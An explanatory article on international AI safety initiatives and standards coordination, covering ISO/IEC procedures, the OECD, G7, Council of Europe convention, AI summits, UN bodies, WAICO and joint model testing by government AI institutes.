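# International AI safety initiatives and the coordination of AI standards

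## What a technical standard is and how one is made

International AI safety initiatives are standing efforts by governments, United Nations bodies, testing institutes and standards organisations to make artificial intelligence safe and trustworthy. They produce principles, treaties, scientific reports, tests of particular models and technical standards. Their remits overlap and their members differ, so a company that sells one AI product in several countries can face several vocabularies, lists of requirements and tests. Coordinating AI standards means keeping these vocabularies, requirements and tests consistent. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, warned that separate national and regional requirements raise compliance costs and slow collaboration across borders. The ICC has an interest in the matter because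 its members would bear those costs, but the UN General Assembly made a similar point in September 2024, when it called on standards organisations to work together on compatible AI standards.

### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the general AI standards. They define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, to achieve "the optimum degree of order in a given context". The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli use a wider definition, which covers any rules that expert bodies write for the quality or performance of a product or practice, including those written by business consortia and open-source communities. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford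 researchers Roberts and Ziosi compare the two definitions and use the narrower one because the wider one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together.

In the narrow sense, a standard comes from a standards body, an organisation with formal procedures for writing standards, and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Besides ISO and IEC, the main standards bodies for AI are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the engineers' association IEEE, and three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

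Principles, treaties and laws are related to technical standards. A principle states an aim and leaves the means open, so checking a product against a principle such as transparency requires first deciding what to look at. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and by the ICC's count in mid-2025 its 38 members, the European Union and nine other countries adhered to them. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and usually reaches companies only through the laws those states then pass. A law binds everyone within its scope, and regulators or courts enforce it.

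A code of practice describes good conduct for a particular group, and its writers need not go through a standards body's rounds of voting. The ICC describes the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models as a bridge until formal standards exist. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Running a model on it gives a score, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

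Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, engineering consortia such as MLCommons and government AI institutes publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports. According to Roberts and Ziosi, these often function much like formal standards in practice.

### Managing an organisation and testing a product

Ashley Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a column for the professional association IAPP, separates standards that set objectives for an organisation from those that set targets for the AI system itself. Management system standards belong to the first group because they set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. The most prominent one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which India's standards organisation reissued without changes as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

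An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 first works out its role, such as developer, provider or customer, and which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses what could go wrong for itself, individuals and societies, and chooses measures, called controls, to address the risks. It compares these with a list of 38 controls in an annex, such as recording where data came from or giving outsiders a way to report harm. It may leave some out, but it has to justify each omission in a statement of applicability. A separate impact assessment covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Internal audits, management reviews and corrections follow, at intervals the organisation plans.

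None of this sets a maximum error rate or a minimum safety score. One control requires the organisation to define its own measures for verifying an AI system and its own criteria for using them. Two firms that sell software for ranking job applicants could both conform even if one tests only for differences between men and women while the other also tests for differences by age, with a different tolerance. The omission is deliberate, because the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for technical work, bar management system standards from containing test methods or performance levels for an organisation's products (ISO/IEC, 2026).

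A test method standard specifies what to measure, on what material and how to calculate the result, and sometimes sets a pass mark. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) gives the example of ITU's own standard ITU-T F.781.2, which contains test protocols and evidence thresholds for AI-driven medical software. Two laboratories that apply the same protocol to the same software have a fair chance of getting the same result, whereas two auditors who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 may have seen entirely different tests.

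### From proposal to publication

International AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Its members are countries, and each takes part through one organisation, its national body, which casts its vote. India's is the Bureau of Indian Standards. In joint committees each country has a single vote, even if it has separate organisations for ISO and IEC. Participating members (P-members) must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. Observing members (O-members) receive the documents and may comment.

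Until recently ISO, IEC and their joint committee each added a supplement to the shared rules. ISO (2026) told its members in May that a single edition would replace them all from 5 October 2026. Under that edition a standard goes through these stages:

| Stage | Text | Who responds | What it takes to move on | Time for responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote | Two-thirds in favour, and enough members naming experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
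| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | P- and O-members comment | Consensus among P-members | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote | Same majorities as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
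| Publication | International Standard | ISO or IEC staff correct errors | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

A national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or certain partner organisations can make a proposal. It needs approval in a vote, and at least four P-members must name experts to work on it, or five if the committee has 17 or more P-members. A no vote without a stated reason does not count. The experts then write the working draft, acting in a personal capacity even though their national bodies appointed them.

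Countries first submit national positions at the committee draft stage. They comment on the draft, the committee must respond to every comment, and new drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to be heard but no veto. The committee's leaders alone decide whether consensus exists, though in case of doubt they can rely on a two-thirds vote. The chair may skip this stage when the experts already agree.

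At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body, including those outside the committee. To pass, it needs the support of at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members (P-members) that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 24 for and 6 against, which is 80 per cent in favour. If ten other countries also vote and five of them oppose the draft, 11 of the 40 votes are against, or 27.5 per cent, and the draft fails. Countries that never sent an expert can therefore stop a text that most of the committee wants. Abstentions are not counted, nor are votes against without technical comments, and a country may not make a vote in favour conditional on changes.

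A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee usually sends a revised text to a final vote, which is yes or no because the technical content can no longer change.

The fixed periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks if every draft succeeds on the first attempt. Writing, meetings and answering comments take most of the remaining time. ITU says traditional standards bodies usually take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

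A committee that cannot wait for an International Standard, or cannot agree on one, can publish a lighter document. A Technical Specification can contain requirements on a subject still under development and needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority and lasts at most six years. A Technical Report contains information but no requirements. The rules allow two Technical Specifications on an unsettled subject to offer competing solutions, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard.

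The other bodies differ mainly in who takes part. ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies, universities and other organisations join as sector members and help with the drafting, but only member states decide on texts with policy or regulatory consequences. IEEE has no national delegations. Its participants vote as individuals or, in some projects, on behalf of a company or other organisation, and a draft needs 75 per cent approval from the group that votes on it.

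CEN and CENELEC are more like ISO and IEC, since their members are national bodies. But once a European standard passes the vote, CEN and CENELEC members must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, whereas ISO and IEC members can choose whether to adopt an international standard. ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications, admits companies directly.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

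An ISO or IEC vote to approve a standard does not oblige any company to use it. The strongest pressure to adopt a standard comes from law. Legislators can make a standard mandatory by writing it into a regulation, or they can accept compliance with it as one way of meeting the law, as the EU does through its presumption of conformity. The ICC stresses that citing a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend the requirement.

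Trade law also pushes governments towards international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, countries should base their technical regulations on such standards where they exist. Article 2.4 lets them depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy aim. This exception is broad, and Roberts and Ziosi say standards diverge in practice as a result.

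Buyers can have a similar effect. A government can require a standard in its tenders, and the ICC urges governments to do this instead of inventing their own requirements, partly because it helps smaller companies find a common approach when they haven't heard about the work on standards. Private customers can write a standard into their contracts, and in some industries suppliers get certified because a few dominant buyers demand it. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen as easily in AI, because general-purpose models are used in so many sectors that no one group of buyers has the same leverage.

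All of these routes depend on conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that something meets a standard or a law. A certificate usually follows a check by an independent body, and it spares the customer from examining the supplier directly. Auditors need rules too, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of those who certify AI management systems.

No public dataset records who adopts which standard, which is partly why Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts for their June 2025 paper. Companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, and the paper cites the AI developer Anthropic as an example. But the interviewees described low adoption of international AI standards overall. One reason they gave was that these standards overlap with documents from consortia and government institutes.

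### Three levels of consistency

Casovan reports that Canada's database of AI and data standards listed 420 relevant standards and the United Kingdom's AI Standards Hub listed more than 500, although both totals include general standards on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Two documents or two bodies may agree on vocabulary, requirements or test results, but agreement on one does not imply agreement on the others.

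ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001 relies on it, but standards still define "risk" differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for writers of safety standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The chance that a product sells better than planned is therefore a risk only under the first definition. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 acknowledges that definitions vary between sectors and leaves each organisation to adopt one that suits its context. The ICC lists differences over risk, transparency and robustness among the sources of divergence between bodies, but considers it unclear whether they will matter much in practice.

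Requirements can differ even when the terms mean the same thing. Two bodies might define "impact assessment" identically, but one might require it once before launch while the other also requires it at planned intervals, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company that meets the first requirement would still have to repeat the assessment to meet the second.

Test results are even harder to compare. Suppose two laboratories agree on what a harmful answer is and that a chatbot should refuse to give one. The first asks each question once, while the second asks each question ten times and records a failure if any answer is harmful. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the first laboratory will report a failure rate of about 5 per cent and the second about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

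Agreement at one level does not ensure agreement at the next, because each level leaves choices open. A definition imposes no duties, and a duty to verify an AI system does not specify which test to run. Different people, with different interests, often make those choices. A country can easily adopt a shared definition of bias, but adopting a shared limit on bias may mean changing its discrimination law, and Roberts and Ziosi point out that such laws vary widely between jurisdictions. Two laboratories may also reproduce each other's numbers exactly while their governments disagree about which number makes a product unsafe.

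## International AI safety initiatives, their scope and their members

Governments reach most of their common positions on AI in intergovernmental groups rather than standards bodies. Most of what these groups publish is too imprecise to test a product against, but it gives standards writers aims and definitions. The groups differ in what they produce, which AI they cover, who may join and whether compliance is mandatory.

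### The OECD principles and the G7 code of conduct

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence covers all AI systems. Its five principles for the organisations and people that build or operate AI concern benefit to people and the planet, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. The OECD revised the text in 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political promise that no court can enforce.

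The OECD has probably done most for consistency through its definition of AI. The 2023 version defines an AI system as a machine that works out from its inputs how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a text or a decision. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted this definition almost unchanged for its AI convention, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant. The G20, whose members include China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019, so the OECD principles have influence beyond the countries that formally adhere to them. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) note in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that the Global Partnership on AI, a network of governments and experts, also rests on a shared commitment to the OECD's Recommendation.

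The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, publicly reporting their capabilities and limits, and labelling AI-generated content. Another is to help write international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.

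Companies follow the code voluntarily, and since February 2025 they have been able to report how they do so through a framework run by the OECD. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can learn, for example, that two companies both test for dangerous capabilities before release. But the companies describe their own practices and the framework prescribes no common test, so readers cannot tell which company's model did better. In terms of the three levels of consistency, the framework gives companies a shared list of topics but leaves the detailed requirements and test results to them.

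### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among these initiatives that regulates AI itself. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each state that joins must have measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic institutions and the courts, and ensure transparency, oversight and accountability. The measures should be stronger where harm is more severe or more probable. The convention leaves the choice of measures to states and contains no test method, threshold or list of required documents.

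The Council of Europe's AI convention always covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Once the convention binds both countries, a private bank that scores loan applicants with AI will come under its principles in Norway, but Ukraine can deal with such a bank differently. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and most research on systems not yet available for use is exempt.

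Each state that joins the treaty must name an independent body to oversee compliance at home. Within two years of joining, it must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all member states. States settle disputes with each other by negotiation, and the treaty provides for no court or fines.

The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The Dutch database lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its countries is listed as a separate signatory. The three required ratifications from member states will therefore most likely have to come from the 15 European signatories outside the EU, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and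 Ukraine. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, still reported only one ratification in September. Under the three-month rule, the convention can take effect in January 2027 at the earliest.

Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal review and new national rules, which take longer than signing. Governments may also be politically reluctant to ratify because the Conference of the Parties would start to interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out. Signing already earns them some credit for supporting AI rules based on human rights. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a binding treaty in form that works mostly as a signal for now. Signing does have some legal effect, since the law of treaties bars signatories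 from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

### The summits, from Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits have no charter and no fixed membership. The host government sends the invitations and sets the theme, and each delegation decides whether to sign the declaration at the end. None of the declarations is legally binding.

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In their declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these models. They also backed a scientific review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report.

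In Seoul in May 2024, leaders set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement that was more specific about risk, agreeing to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. China attended but did not sign it. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level. The meeting also led to the Network, through which government AI institutes work together on testing.

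The Paris statement of February 2025 was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities included digital divides, market concentration, work and energy use, and it listed safety as one of several qualities AI should have. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The US government published no comparable explanation, but Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If these were the governments' real reasons, it would have been hard to write one text that gave the British more on security and also met the American objection to regulation.

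All three powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact a year later. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists its seven pillars, which include skills, wider access, AI in science and trustworthy AI, and adds that every G7 member signed. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the text contains no concrete commitments, though it highlights voluntary projects such as pooling AI research capabilities across countries. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers on the summit's closing Saturday. More apparently endorsed it later, since Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government information site, gives a total of 91.

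*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The summit declarations support this, although the shift began earlier, with the broader goals of Seoul and the agenda in Paris. The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the wording on dangerous models became less detailed. The vaguer text may have attracted the extra signatures, but the later hosts also invited more countries. Either way, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much governments agree on safety.

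Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is thus a headline theme again. The Swiss also want to establish stable processes for international dialogue, which the series has lacked as it moves between hosts. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

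### The United Nations bodies of 2026

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments can discuss the panel's findings. All 193 member states created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a General Assembly resolution (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Its 40 members are researchers from different disciplines and regions who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI and does not prescribe policies.

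The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the panel cautioned that the evidence governments need for AI policy may arrive too late for them to act on it. Standards writers face a similar problem, because a test method needs settled evidence about what to measure, and the products change while that evidence accumulates.

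The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, first met in Geneva a few days later. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI, describes the Dialogue as the place where the panel's evidence is turned into direction for policymakers. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of ITU, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The next Dialogue is due in 2027, and Anja Kaspersen of IEEE thought a treaty before then would be difficult.

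President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin presented the AI for Good Global Commission that same week at AI for Good, ITU's annual AI summit. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The American and Chinese governments are not represented. Its task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it cannot make rules. ITU and UNESCO set up a similar Broadband Commission in 2010, and about a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of its advocacy.

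Civil society groups and academics have no seats on the commission, and an open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that states and companies alone cannot shape AI governance. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with marginalised or vulnerable people hear soonest from the people AI affects. Civil society did attend the Geneva meetings. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the Dialogue.

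The objection is fair because the commission is supposed to build trust, yet it has given seats to companies that sell AI and none to the groups most likely to report failures. Since the commission has no authority, the excluded groups have lost influence over an agenda, but not a vote on any rule. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, responded by planning its own event called "Not AI for Good".

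### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the resulting body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

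WAICO has a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Any state may join. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists all 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* and reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership after the signing. Sixteen of the members are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, they account for nearly half of the world's territory and population.

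WAICO's aims cover AI in general and put development first. SESEC names three priorities: building capacity in poorer countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. But *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's main functions. WAICO could take up this work through its Council, which may create working groups. A vote there would not make a document an ISO or IEC standard, but 37 governments could agree to use the same text in their procurement or regulation. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be genuinely plural or its members will in practice adopt standards led by China.

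China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, in a speech the next day, called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Guterres also said in the speech that a handful of countries could not govern AI. No G7 country is a member of WAICO.

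### The initiatives side by side

| Initiative | What it produces | Which AI it covers | Who belongs | What binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Principles, recommendations to governments, a definition of AI | All AI systems | 38 OECD members, the EU and nine other countries (mid-2025) | Political commitment only |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Code of conduct and published company reports | The most advanced AI systems | G7 and EU; companies report directly | Nothing; reporting is voluntary |
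| Council of Europe convention | Treaty obligations on states | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law; defence excluded | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Will bind states that ratify; not yet in force |
| AI summits | Declarations and company commitments | Frontier AI at first, now AI in general | Whoever the host invites | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Reports on evidence | Non-military AI | 40 individual researchers | Nothing; reports do not prescribe policy |
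| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among governments | Non-military AI | Open to all 193 UN member states | Nothing |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Advocacy and practical projects | AI in general, with a focus on access | More than 40 leaders from states, the UN and companies | Nothing |
| WAICO | Capacity building and cooperation; possibly work on standards | AI in general | 37 countries, led by China | Founding agreement sets up the organisation; no rules for AI companies |

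### Four countries across the initiatives

The **United Kingdom** belongs to almost all of these groups, with WAICO the main exception. It is a member of the OECD and the G7, has signed the Council of Europe convention, and hosted the first summit. It refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the next one.

The **United States** belongs to the same groups but has changed its position more sharply. It signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and three weeks later the American delegation refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The United States remains a signatory to the convention but has not ratified it. Several American companies have seats on the AI for Good commission, but the government does not.

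**China** is outside the OECD, the G7 and the convention. It signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, takes part in the UN bodies as a member state and founded WAICO. Like the United States, it is represented on the AI for Good commission only by a company. China therefore has the least influence over the written rules in the groups whose texts apply most directly to developers of advanced models, especially the Hiroshima Process, even though Chinese companies build some of those models. The Seoul commitments are a partial exception because Zhipu AI signed them.

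**Kenya** has less AI industry than the other three but is better connected than China in some respects. It signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, is a founding member of WAICO and belongs to the Network, which includes the United States and the United Kingdom. None of the other three is in both WAICO and the Network. According to *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026), Kenya also helped establish the UN panel and Dialogue. But it had not adhered to the OECD principles by mid-2025, and it has no vote in the G7.

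Kenya and China cannot simply decide to join the Council of Europe's AI convention. Until it enters into force, only the EU, Council of Europe members and the non-members that helped to draft it may sign. After that, the Council can invite other countries, but only if every party agrees. Only the UN gives Kenya, China, the United States and the United Kingdom all a seat by right. All four also signed the Bletchley Declaration, but China did not sign the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement at the Paris summit.

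The convention's signatories and WAICO's members both promise safe and trustworthy AI, but only one country, Georgia, belongs to both groups.

### The same subject in several groups

Several groups now review the evidence on AI risk. The UN panel does this for the General Assembly, and the International AI Safety Report for the governments that took part in the summits. Finlay also lists the Singapore Consensus, which covers research priorities, and a forthcoming safety report from the Global South, and observes that such efforts have largely proceeded in isolation. If two panels estimate the same risk differently, they are not obliged to reconcile their figures.

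Developers of advanced models can join two voluntary schemes with similar provisions. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments, which call for a published safety framework, and also answer the OECD questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. The New Delhi declaration, the AI for Good commission and WAICO all address access to AI for poorer countries.

The problem for companies is mainly uncertainty. Faveri and colleagues find that firms do not know which principles, frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. New rule-makers face a dilemma, because writing distinct rules may improve on existing ones but complicates the landscape further, while copying keeps things simple but entrenches the existing rules. The dilemma is real even though Google's philanthropic arm funded this research and Google would gain from simpler rules.

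Taking part in these initiatives requires staff and attention from governments. The first Global Dialogue was meeting in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the AI for Good summit was held the same week, and the WAICO signing followed in Shanghai on 16 July. A ministry that wanted a say in all three needed negotiators in two cities within eleven days, soon after the G7 had met in June. Large foreign ministries can manage that, but small ones have to choose which meetings to attend.

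Some practical gaps remain despite more international meetings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Most do relatively well on institutions, but fewer than 30 per cent have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The exchange of risk information across borders is among the clearest weaknesses. The assessment relies on public information up to August 2026, so it may miss confidential channels between governments.

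Overlap between initiatives also has benefits. A government that declines to endorse one text can endorse another, as the United States did at the Paris and New Delhi summits. China could discuss catastrophic risk with Western governments at Bletchley although it belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. Countries that belong to more than one group can carry ideas between them. Brazil, for example, adheres to the OECD principles and is a member of WAICO, so if WAICO starts to harmonise standards, at least one member will already have accepted the OECD's definition of AI.

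## How government AI institutes test the same model and compare results

In three published joint exercises, the government institutes in the Network tested the same models and compared the results. The exercises are direct evidence about the third level of consistency, agreement on test results, because they show how much results can differ between careful laboratories and, in several cases, why.

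### Ten members and a new name

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they met in San Diego, adopted its present name and made the UK coordinator.

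The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the group's new name to its evolving priorities and to the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 blog post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation.

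Neither gives a specific reason for dropping the word "safety". Two members had already dropped it from the names of their own institutes: Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Measuring what a model can do does not commit a government to any view on which risks matter or how to regulate them, so governments that disagree on regulation can more easily share the new mandate. The new mandate also leaves open what anyone should do about a bad result.

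In San Diego the members agreed on several principles. An evaluation needs a stated purpose, its report should allow others to repeat it, and results should come with estimates of uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures. The members left other questions open, such as how flexible a common report template should be, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

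### One model in three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run. They used three public benchmarks and two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the choices they made. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the exercise a proof of concept. The institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

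The GSM8K benchmark consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model answered 89.9 per cent of the problems correctly in Singapore's test and 96.4 per cent in the American one.

The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences in their results to the token limit on the model's replies and to output parsing. Tokens are short pieces of text, and a reply that hits the limit can break off before the answer. Output parsing is the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the reply, and a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong.

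After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, compared with 94.8 ± 0.6 for the UK and 96.4 ± 0.5 for the United States. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than the sum of their margins.

Suppose a law required a model to score at least 90 per cent on GSM8K before schools could use it as a maths tutor. Llama 3.1 405B would have failed by a tenth of a point on Singapore's first run and passed easily on the second, although nobody had changed the model. Singapore could compare its score with those of two other institutes, but a laboratory working alone would have had little reason to doubt a believable score like 89.9 per cent. Under a real law, corrections might also only raise scores, because developers would have a strong motive to look for errors in the test only if their models failed.

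The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave. This time the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
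|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, and tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

With a pass mark of 80, the model would pass in the United States and fail in the other two countries. Debugging could not resolve this difference, because none of the three institutes had made a mistake. The right score depends on the purpose. Tuning the prompt, as the Americans did, is the better way to measure the most a model can do, while the British version may be better for measuring what an ordinary user will get. The members suggested reporting the whole range of scores across prompts. They also discussed registering the method before testing, which would make it harder to choose a prompt after seeing the scores.

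Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The prompts contained worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, so the scores may have understated what the model could do in other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

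### Ten languages and the problem of the grader

The next exercise, in 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards, the training and filters that should stop it from helping with harmful requests, work as well in other languages as in English. Native speakers had a large part in the exercise. Singapore led it, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

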